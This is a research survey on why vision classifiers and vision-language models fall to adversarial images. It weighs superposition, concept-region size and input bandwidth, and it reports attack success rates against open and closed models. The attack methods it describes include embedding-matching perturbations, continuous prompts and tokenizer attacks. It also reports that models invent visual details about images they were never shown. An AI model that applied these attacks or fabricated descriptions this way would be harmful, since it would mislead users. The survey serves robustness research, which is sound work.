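Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network. Researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of a layer's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction stands for one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its vectors with a fixed number of active features. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust classifiers have fewer features to store, because adversarial training makes them stop using fragile patterns. Their vectors would then be easier to rebuild even if overlap never caused the vulnerability.

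They also found that, in the last stage of the ordinary ResNet-18, a clean photograph activated 126 features on average and one perturbed by a many-step attack activated 351. This increase is what one would expect if attacks work by changing many features slightly. But a photograph perturbed by a one-step attack activated only 128, and they did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size.

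Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how each perturbation would affect classes other than the original and new answers, then compared these predictions with the actual effects. In one attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car", for example, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

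| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar damage | Accuracy under attack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

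The correlation is high where the overlap is high, as the account predicts. Part of this follows from the setup, because a perturbation that can change only two numbers has few ways to affect ten classes.

The last column is a bigger problem, because accuracy under attack hardly moved even though overlap between the classes fell by four-fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest. Of the images that the classifier got right before the attack, the share it still got right under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues read the flat column as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did depend on the layer's width. That seems right, but the flat column also means that overlap in the final layer cannot be the main reason these classifiers are fragile. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but the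 experiment did not measure it. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

### Whether robust networks store fewer features

If overlap causes the vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They used sparse autoencoders to compute an effective number of features,

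F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is feature i's share of the total activation. If 50 features are equally active, F is 50, and if one feature dominates, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training up to doubled F on easy two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 of normal width trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

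This result is hard to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's result for the same network design, though they used ImageNet and measured something different. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, and Bereska and colleagues warn against treating F as a literal count. Their result is good evidence against the claim that a network must give up features to become robust, but weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because a network could store more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from their overlaps. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

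### Deep, narrow networks

Another objection concerns the shape of the network. If narrow layers force features to overlap more, a deep network with narrow layers should be easier to fool than a shallow one with wide layers when both have the same accuracy and number of parameters, but experiments have found the opposite.

Defenders of the account reply that it doesn't imply that the deep network has more superposition. If both networks learn the same features and have the same number of neurons, they may pack those features equally tightly. The critics answer that each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the image, so a thin layer must carry more of it per neuron.

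The critics' point holds only if every layer has to represent all the features at once. A deep network might process a few at a time and discard those it no longer needs, and depth also changes many other things about what a network learns. The objection is therefore moderate at best, and would be strong only if someone measured how much features overlap in matched deep and shallow networks and the results supported it.

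### Why perturbations look like noise and why they transfer

According to Gorton and Lewis, many perturbations look like noise because the attacker reaches the target indirectly, through other features that overlap with it. A perturbation that adds a little of a hundred such features, which are otherwise unrelated, would not look like a picture of anything.

This account fits perturbations made on a single network better than those that transfer to other networks. People could often name the object in Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations. If what the classifiers had in common were mostly interference, we would expect those perturbations to show a jumble of unrelated features.

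To explain why attacks transfer between networks, Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks might arrange their features alike because the same features occur together in their training images. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training copies of their toy network from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, each copy arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were linked in pairs, 33% did. When a single pattern governed which inputs occurred together, the copies reached nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement makes no difference, as in the proof by Gupta and colleagues.

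Their vision transformers also learned similar overlaps from different random starts, such as placing cats close to dogs. But this similarity between runs disappeared when they took a transformer already trained on 14 million images and adapted it to CIFAR-10. This model made almost no errors, and its ten classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time. If very capable models generally separate their classes this well, shared overlaps between classes can't explain why perturbations transfer between models, though overlaps among the many finer features inside them still could.

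The experiment with shifted labels is also hard for this account to explain, because the new classifier could not have learned to recognise real deer from features unrelated to deer. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This works if the features that overlap with "deer" also tend to appear in photographs of deer, which the closeness of cats and dogs makes plausible. But then the perturbation contains patterns that predict the label, and the explanation is largely the same as the one from non-robust features. Pure interference better explains Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled only the classifier they were made on.

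### Testing the account in a vision-language model

Nobody has directly tested the account in a frontier vision-language model, and outsiders can't, because the test requires access to the model's internal vectors. Stevinson and colleagues leave the test to future work. Their closest work is a preliminary study of a CLIP encoder, using sparse autoencoders that split its 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. When they passed perturbed images through an autoencoder at one layer at a time, the encoder still misclassified 89% to 99% of them. The autoencoders therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work, which is a precondition for the test.

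The next step would be to perturb an image of a panda until an open model's output, such as LLaVA's, changes to "dog", then split the change in the "dog" reading into the terms of the readout formula. If most of the change came from hundreds of small shifts in features unrelated to dogs, that would strongly support interference. If it came from the dog feature itself, or from features such as a muzzle and floppy ears, the perturbation would be working more like a faint picture of a dog, and superposition would explain little of the effect.

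Researchers could test this account more decisively by training an encoder to keep the same features with much less overlap at every layer, then attacking it with the same budget. If it were just as easy to fool, superposition could not be the main cause of its vulnerability, regardless of the results in toy networks.

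## The account from concept regions that are too large

Superposition explains adversarial images by the way a network stores features. In March 2026, a group of researchers proposed an account that does not require identifying any features. It concerns the set of all images that a network would confidently call a cat, including images that no camera would take. If this set is large enough, every picture is close to some member of it, so an attacker can get the answer "cat" by changing any picture slightly.

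The researchers call the set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat". They estimate that it has far more dimensions than the human concept and conclude that networks and people have very different concepts. The regions of ordinary classifiers seem to have many dimensions, but the conclusion about concepts is much less certain.

### Measuring a region

For a classifier, the region for class c is the set of images x with

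p_c(x) ≥ τ,

where p_c(x) is the probability the network gives to the class and τ is a high threshold, such as 0.8. CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" contains every image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's embedding.

To sample a region, the researchers started from random pixel noise and followed the gradient until the image passed the threshold. They repeated this up to a million times and estimated in how many independent ways the resulting images varied. One estimate, the participation ratio, is

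(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the images along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.

The other estimate divides each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a set of d dimensions, the share of images for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20. This method underestimates d when d is large, because even a million samples are too few.

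To estimate the human concept, the researchers applied the same two methods to ordinary photographs of the class.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio of the region | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
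| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

### From dimension to distance

The number of distinguishable images in a set grows exponentially with the set's dimension. If a set extends far enough in each dimension to allow ten distinguishable settings, it contains 10²⁰ distinguishable images with 20 dimensions and 10³⁰⁶⁰ with 3,060.

A simple model connects dimension to distance. Treat the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. If it is wide enough, a random image differs from it only in the other D − d directions. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the expected squared distance from a random image to the region is about

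(D − d)/6.

For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance from a typical image to the region is about 509 if the region has 20 dimensions and only 2 if it has 3,060. An ordinary perturbation, which changes every pixel value by 8/255, moves an image by a squared distance of about 3. In this model, the distance from a typical image to a region of 3,060 dimensions is therefore about as far as an ordinary perturbation can move it.

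### The test on 18 networks

If the account is correct, robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions should lie farther from a random image. The researchers tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Most of the classifiers had undergone some form of adversarial training.

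Both predictions held. The regions' dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, and the average squared distance from random noise rose from near zero for the largest regions to about 600 for the smallest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

Samples from an ordinary network looked like noise, as did those from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, whose regions had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. Some samples from a network with 71% accuracy under attack were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer, and these came from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But even the most robust networks had regions with many more dimensions than the photographs, and their samples varied along directions that matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

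The correlation between dimension and distance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sampling method partly produces it. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. If the region is close to the starting point, the search stops after a small change, and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. A high participation ratio may then mostly reflect the short distance. One critic started the search from plain colours instead and got a participation ratio of about 3, which is the number of ways plain colours can vary. This shows that the estimate depends heavily on the starting images, not that the regions really have three dimensions.

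The distances also don't explain why attacks succeed on the more robust networks. A squared distance of 600 is about 200 times the squared distance a perturbation of 8/255 can cover, yet the network with 71% accuracy under attack still got 29% of test images wrong. The search may have missed nearer points, and an attacker needs only a wrong answer, not a confident one. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how close the particular photograph is to a wrong answer, and the average distance to a confident region is a poor guide to that.

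### Whether the human concept is so small

The human estimate measures existing photographs of cats, while the network's estimate measures everything the network would classify as a cat. People also recognize cats in drawings, odd colours and grainy pictures. If people still see a cat after any sufficiently faint change to a cat photograph, the human region extends in all 3,072 dimensions, like the network's. The same critic surrounded recognizable objects with strong noise, which raised both estimates for the human concept to roughly 250, about the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

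This objection removes the comparison between 10 and 3,060, but people would still not call the noise images cats. That difference between people and the models doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension.

A set can also have many dimensions and hardly any volume. A region made of thin threads or scattered specks could come close to every image while containing almost none of them. The CLIP results suggest something like this. A region's share of all possible images is the probability that it contains a uniformly random image, which is white noise. White noise has a similarity of about 0.25 with the texts, far below the threshold of 0.6, so CLIP's regions must contain a negligible share of all images, even though they have at least 135,000 dimensions.

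The threshold also excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms from the region for "a photo of a bedroom", because ordinary photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with short descriptions. The region contains images optimized to score far higher than any real example, and it is doubtful that these represent CLIP's concept of a bedroom. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension. Since the letters don't express a concept, the dimension probably reflects how CLIP's encoder responds to optimized noise in general.

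### Large regions in good classifiers

A classifier can be robust even when its regions extend in every dimension, so the researchers' argument that a network can't become robust unless its regions shrink towards the dimension of human ones is false as a general principle. For example, a rule could sort images into dark and light by their average brightness. Each class would take up about half of all possible images and extend in every dimension, yet a black image's average brightness would have to rise by half the full range before the rule called it light. The rule is robust because its large regions are far from typical members of the other class.

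Earlier results also complicate the link between small regions and good concepts. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), two of whom also worked on the 2026 study, estimated dimension differently. They took a photograph from another class, chose a random flat slice of image space through it, and searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. The fewer dimensions the slice needs to reach the region, the more dimensions the region must have. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so every region had more than 3,000. This supports the claim that such regions are very large, without relying on the spread of noisy starting images.

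But Fort and colleagues found that better networks usually had larger regions. The regions' dimension rose with wider networks and more training data, and networks with larger regions did better both on images with random noise and on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage. A network that can't have learned what a cat is, because its training labels were randomly shuffled, had smaller regions. The one exception was averaging several networks' answers, which improved accuracy but reduced dimension.

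The two sets of results may be compatible, because Fort and colleagues did not measure resistance to adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training may shrink regions for reasons that don't apply to ordinary training. But if memorizing random labels reduces dimension, then dimension can't be a general measure of how far a network's concepts are from human ones.

### Confident answers to noise

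A classifier with ten labels has to divide its probability among them even when the image shows none of the ten. It could give each label 10%, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about such inputs. They also found a training method that greatly reduced this confidence without making the network worse at its original task. Much of a region's size may therefore come from training that doesn't teach the network to reject strange inputs.

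Other researchers have given classifiers the option to reject an input. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) describes a digit classifier with an extra class trained on random noise and averages of two different digits. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

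The lack of a "none of these" option explains a classifier's confident answers to noise better than it explains its errors on adversarial photographs. When a classifier labels a slightly perturbed photograph of a panda as a dog, "panda" was one of the available labels. The objection also doesn't apply to CLIP's regions, which depend on an image's similarity to one text and not on a choice between labels.

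### Models that answer in free text

A vision-language model can answer that an image is just noise, so it doesn't need a separate class for rejection. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test in which seven open models could choose "unknown". Under heavy noise, Gemma-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-32B 81%, but the other five chose it at most 16% of the time. On images without added noise, all seven almost never chose it. At least two of the models could therefore tell noise from a usable picture. Testing a classifier without such an option would not reveal this ability.

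What counts as a concept's region is also less clear in these models, because the model's answer depends on the question. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether a noisy image shows a cat but never mention a cat when asked to describe the image. The cat region would then be much larger for the first question than for the second. The CLIP results are the closest available evidence, but they concern only an encoder.

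Researchers could measure both regions in an open vision-language model, starting the search from noise, plain colours and photographs, and then ask people the same questions about the resulting images. If the model freely described many of the images as cats and people saw only noise, this would be good evidence that the model and people apply the concept differently to unusual inputs, but it would not show that they use different features on ordinary photographs.

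Large regions also don't explain why adversarial images transfer between models. If the "dog" region is large in both GPT-5 and Claude, every panda image might be close to an image that each model classifies as a dog, but the nearest such image could lie in a different direction for each model. A single perturbation works on both only if their "dog" regions overlap near the panda, and the size of the regions alone doesn't guarantee that.

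### Older arguments that nearby errors are unavoidable

Researchers had blamed high-dimensional geometry before, but they usually pointed to the dimension of the images or of the data, which training can't change. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures. Add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each value of an image, and suppose the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong. If a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers, the nearest error lies at a distance of

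−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it. Spread evenly, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by only about 1/255.

Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances that the formula for a flat boundary predicts. In one example, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda image for a miniature poodle. These versions were typically 31.4 away from the original image. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

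They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy versions are errors, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers the noisy images and not the original photograph, and one adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations without improving on noisy images. The theorem applies to any way of labelling images, including a person's. If people also misread 1% of pictures at that level of noise, at least half of those pictures would lie within the same distance of an error. On this argument, nearby errors show that a classifier makes mistakes on noisy images, but not that its concepts are foreign.

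Other proofs go further and conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), several of them show that when data are spread out in certain ways, most of the data lie close to an error, even when errors are rare. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, replied that natural images may not be spread out like this, and noted that people classify images robustly, though imperfectly. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small part of image space. If every class is concentrated in this way and the classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof gives no general way to find it. That classifier assigns everything within the perturbation budget of a class's typical images to that class, so even its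 regions extend in every dimension.

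## Why pixels are easier to attack than text

In the explanations so far, the errors come from inside the network, whether from its features, how it stores them, or the size of its concept regions. Another possibility is that pixels give an attacker many more ways to change the input than words do. An attacker could then use the pixels to make a model answer "dog" even if its concept of a panda is good. The input channel explains much of why errors are so easy to find in images, but not why they exist.

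### Two search problems

An attacker can change pixels in small steps along the gradient, but can't do this with text, because a typed prompt can only use the vectors of existing tokens. The gradient may show which direction to move the vector for "panda", but there is usually no other token's vector a short way in that direction. The attacker has to try replacement tokens and see what they do.

A text attack that tries every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each of 20 positions, one position at a time, takes two million runs of the model and can still miss tokens that work only in combination. The image attack by Jia and colleagues took 300 gradient steps.

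In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a random string of tokens, recorded the scores it assigned to possible next tokens, and tried to recover the string from those scores. A solution always existed, because the original string had produced the scores. Their method replaces each unknown token with an adjustable mixture of the whole vocabulary, so that the search can follow a gradient, and then picks the token with the largest share. It recovered single tokens at least 99.9% of the time. For strings of ten tokens, it succeeded 13.6% of the time on the smallest of five models and at most 0.3% of the time on the others.

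Recovering one particular string is harder than finding any string that causes an error, so these figures don't measure how robust text models are. But they show that a search over tokens can fail even when a solution exists. An attacker's failure to find misleading words is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

Text models do make such errors. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) cites earlier findings that typing errors can substantially worsen a model's output even when readers still understand most of the text. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), adding a prompt of up to four well-chosen tokens sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

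A text attacker who wants to avoid notice has even fewer options, because anyone reading the text can see a swapped word. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), which attacks images and captions together, acknowledges that its caption changes are more noticeable than its pixel changes.

### Counting the choices

The difference in room is easy to calculate in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a small image has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives

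150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits.

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give

20 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 332 bits.

A text attacker would need to control about 37,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella, to have as many choices as the image offers.

This count ignores the size of the changes, which also matters. Halving the budget to 4/255 still leaves nine settings per value and 78% of the bits, but attacks on closed models succeed much less often.

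### Fort's scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested whether how much of the input an attacker controls predicts how much of the output they can determine. Fort changed the activations, which are the vectors the model's first layer produces from tokens, instead of swapping the tokens themselves. This makes the input to a text model continuous, like an image.

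Each test used a random text and a random sequence of t tokens as the target. Fort followed the gradient to find a change to the first a vectors that would make the model continue the text with exactly the target sequence. The longest sequence that worked half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

t_max = κa.

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector can determine. Fort also tried changing only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, and requiring one change to produce n different targets after n different texts. Both reduced the attacker's control about as much as expected:

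t_max = κfa/n.

To compare models, Fort calculated how many input bits the attacker needs for each bit of output,

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V),

where d is the length of a vector, p the 16 bits that store each number, and V the vocabulary size, about 50,000.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per input vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
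| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort took this as support for the hypothesis that models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because their inputs are much larger than their outputs. Choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits. If image classifiers behaved like these text models, an attacker could force a chosen label with 500 input bits, even at the table's worst rate for the attacker, and an image provides 615,000.

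On Pythia-70M, Fort also tried replacing tokens, testing the whole vocabulary at each position in turn. This attack needed about eight input tokens to determine one output token, whereas a single activation vector determined about 24. The continuous attack was therefore about 200 times stronger per position. But it was weaker per bit, needing 21.7 input bits for each output bit, compared with 8.3 for the token attack. Its advantage seems to come from having more possible values at each position, rather than from the model being especially vulnerable to continuous changes.

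The per-bit comparison is rough because it assumes the model uses all 16 bits of every number. Fort suspected that it uses fewer, and the two figures would be equal if it used only about six. The law is also approximate. Attacking Phi-1 took three times as many input bits per output bit as attacking Pythia-410M, and the attacker had less control over Pythia-2.8B than over the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

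Fort also set no limit on the size of the changes, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with images. The attacker could overwrite the original vectors completely. That is more like replacing a photograph than perturbing it. Fort left tests of limited changes to future work. A fair test would move each word's vector so little that it stayed closer to its own token than to any other, then check whether a model given "panda" answers as if it had been given "dog".

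### Continuous prompts

Later work has confirmed how much control a continuous input gives. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) used optimization to find vectors that go into a language model in place of token vectors. A single one made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. As in Fort's tests, the number of tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens on a smaller model.

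The vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and it reduced the model's uncertainty about the book text by about 4,900 bits. That ratio, about 13 input bits per output bit, is also similar to the one Fort measured on the Pythia models, though slightly lower.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens, but they gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, showed that this test is too lenient. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens this way but got only 0.4% right when it wrote the text unaided. Most of the errors fell on the first two tokens, and each later token depended on those before it. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect unaided reproduction.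 Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so its output can be controlled even under this stricter test.

A text model is therefore easy to control once its input is continuous, which is strong evidence that the form of the input accounts for much of the difference in how easy pixels and text are to attack. But these vectors don't seem to work by conveying the meaning of the text they make the model produce. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors for the same text from different random starts, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. For every pair tested in which both vectors reproduced a text perfectly, some mixture of the two produced errors.

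Tarasov and colleagues also put a vector in front of the text it encoded, then asked the model to choose the best continuation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on one benchmark. On exam questions where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell to nearly zero, although a random vector made little difference. A vector that conveyed the text should have done little harm, because it would only have repeated what was already there. The vector makes the model recite a text but interferes with its ability to use it, which Tarasov and colleagues call "brittle steering".

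Unlike with continuous prompts, a model shown an adversarial image can usually describe the target fluently, and the effect can carry over to other tasks. This may be partly because the continuous prompts were optimized only to produce an exact string of words, while most image attacks are optimized to match the embedding of a real picture. A vector optimized to match a model's internal response to the word "dog" might carry more meaning than one optimized to produce an exact string.

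In tests by Gupta and colleagues, strings of ordinary tokens sometimes transferred between models, while most optimized vectors did not, so continuity doesn't explain transfer. Tokens give the attacker less control over any one model, but many models can take the same text as input. Pixels can be adjusted continuously, and every vision model accepts them.

### Models that turn images into tokens

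Some vision-language models convert an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as they do with text. An encoder first produces a list of vectors h_1, …, h_T. The tokenizer then replaces each with the nearest vector from a learned list e_1, …, e_K:

q_i = the k that minimises ‖h_i − e_k‖.

A fixed vocabulary is not enough to protect a model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) found that models that convert images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary are very fragile. With one such tokenizer, UniTok, perturbations of 2/255 cut accuracy on an easy ten-class test from 99.2% to zero. A language model using UniTok fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about images.

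The vocabulary gives little protection because the attacker doesn't have to choose entries from it directly. The attacker changes pixels instead, and the vectors h_i that the encoder computes before the final rounding step vary continuously with those pixels. The attacker can follow the encoder's gradient to move these vectors until they are nearest to different vocabulary entries. In a text model, tokens give some protection partly because a person typing a prompt has to choose them directly.

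Image tokens also differ from words in that a model can still recognise an image after nearly all its tokens change. With another tokenizer, which uses 128 tokens per image, even failed attacks changed about 125 of them on average, and the model still gave the right answer. A sentence would hardly keep its meaning if someone replaced nearly all its words.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved an image's vectors towards those of a target image, the model's answer changed to match the target. In their examples at 4/255, the model wrote a caption about a Samoyed dog for a still life of fruit, and one about a panda for a train at a station. They needed only the tokenizer for the search, not the language model.

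They also used UniTok's decoder, which turns tokens back into a picture, to see what the altered tokens represented. When the attack aimed at a target image, the rebuilt picture moved towards that image. When it aimed only at a wrong label, the rebuilt picture stayed close to the original, and the classifier labelled the rebuilt picture correctly. So whether a perturbation carries the target's content depends partly on what the attacker optimizes for.

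### Why there are errors to find

Having 615,000 bits of choice gives an attacker a huge number of images to try, but this helps only if at least one permitted image makes the model answer wrongly.

A system's fragility depends on how it combines its inputs, not only on whether it has many continuous inputs and few possible answers. A rule that sorts images into light and dark by average brightness has as many pixel inputs as a vision-language model and only two answers, yet no small perturbation makes it classify a black image as light.

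Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only UniTok's encoder, so that it gave perturbed images nearly the same vectors as the originals. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, the language model's accuracy on questions about the attacked images rose from 10.0% to 47.1%, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell. The attacker could change as many pixel values as before, so the original errors must have depended on what the encoder had learned.

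A large number of possible perturbations, like large concept regions, makes it likely that each model can be misled by at least one perturbation. Neither makes it likely that the same perturbation misleads all of them, so neither can explain why attacks transfer between models.

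## What a fluent description shows about what the model saw

When a perturbation makes a model mistake a panda for a dog, the model usually describes the dog in clear, confident sentences. The clarity comes from the language model, which would write just as clearly about a real dog, so a clear description is weak evidence about how well the vision encoder represented the image.

A wrong description can come from either the encoder or the language model. In an encoder error, the encoder's vectors misrepresent the image. In a language error, the vectors contain the right information but the language model doesn't use it. Encoder errors matter more for the question of whether the model shares human concepts, because a language error can occur even if the encoder represents the image much as a person would.

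### Where a perturbation takes effect

Attacks on closed models mostly work by matching the embeddings of open encoders, which suggests that the error begins in the encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested this idea on four open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They computed each perturbation using only the model's own encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, and then asked the complete model for a one-sentence description. In one example, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance.

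The targeted attacks used 1,000 random pairs of source and target images, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. The description matched the target 41% of the time with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, although the small judge model that compared the descriptions may have counted some harmless differences in wording as successes. An encoder is evidently much easier to disrupt than to steer. But where steering worked, the language model described the target fluently, even though the search had not used it.

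*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reaches the same conclusion for attacks that follow the gradient through both components. Part of its evidence is that random changes to the image restored much of the performance of ordinary models. This is weak support, because such changes act on the pixels and would disrupt a perturbation whichever component it affected. The training results are more informative. Training the connecting network and the language model on perturbed images lowered performance on both perturbed and unaltered images when the encoder was an ordinary CLIP model, but helped when the encoder was already robust. The connecting network and the language model apparently could not learn to correct the ordinary encoder's errors.

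If the vectors resemble those of a dog, "dog" is the right output for the language model. The wording can still hint that the image was perturbed. Answers were often vague when an attack failed. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* that subtle changes to an image's medium frequencies could make captions shorter and less informative. But a perturbation that moves the vectors close to those of a real picture may leave no such hint.

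### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Models also write fluent descriptions when they are given no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The invented details included car number plates and medical findings, and the descriptions did not differ noticeably from those of real images.

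Models can also score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average because the questions contained clues to the answers.

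Comparing a model's answers with and without the image can show whether it invented a description. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this test to identify answers that probably don't depend on the image. Successful targeted attacks pass the test, because a model would be unlikely to name the attacker's chosen person without the perturbed image. Invention can explain why a wrong description sounds confident, and perhaps some of its incidental details, but it can't explain why the description matches the attacker's target.

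### Whether reasoning corrects the error

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on the reasoning models of the time and found that reasoning before answering gave almost no protection. The attack redirected OpenAI's o1 in 94% of cases, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. It redirected Claude 3.7 in 35% of cases with extended thinking and 37% without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81% with thinking and 78% without. These differences are too small to be meaningful with 100 images. As a possible explanation, Li and colleagues suggested that these models reason only in text and share their vision components with the versions that don't reason.

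Later results are similar, including those of Zhao and colleagues for GPT-5. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that including visual steps in a model's reasoning improved accuracy but made the answers more sensitive to changes in the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites findings that long reasoning can reduce a model's attention to the image in favour of the text.

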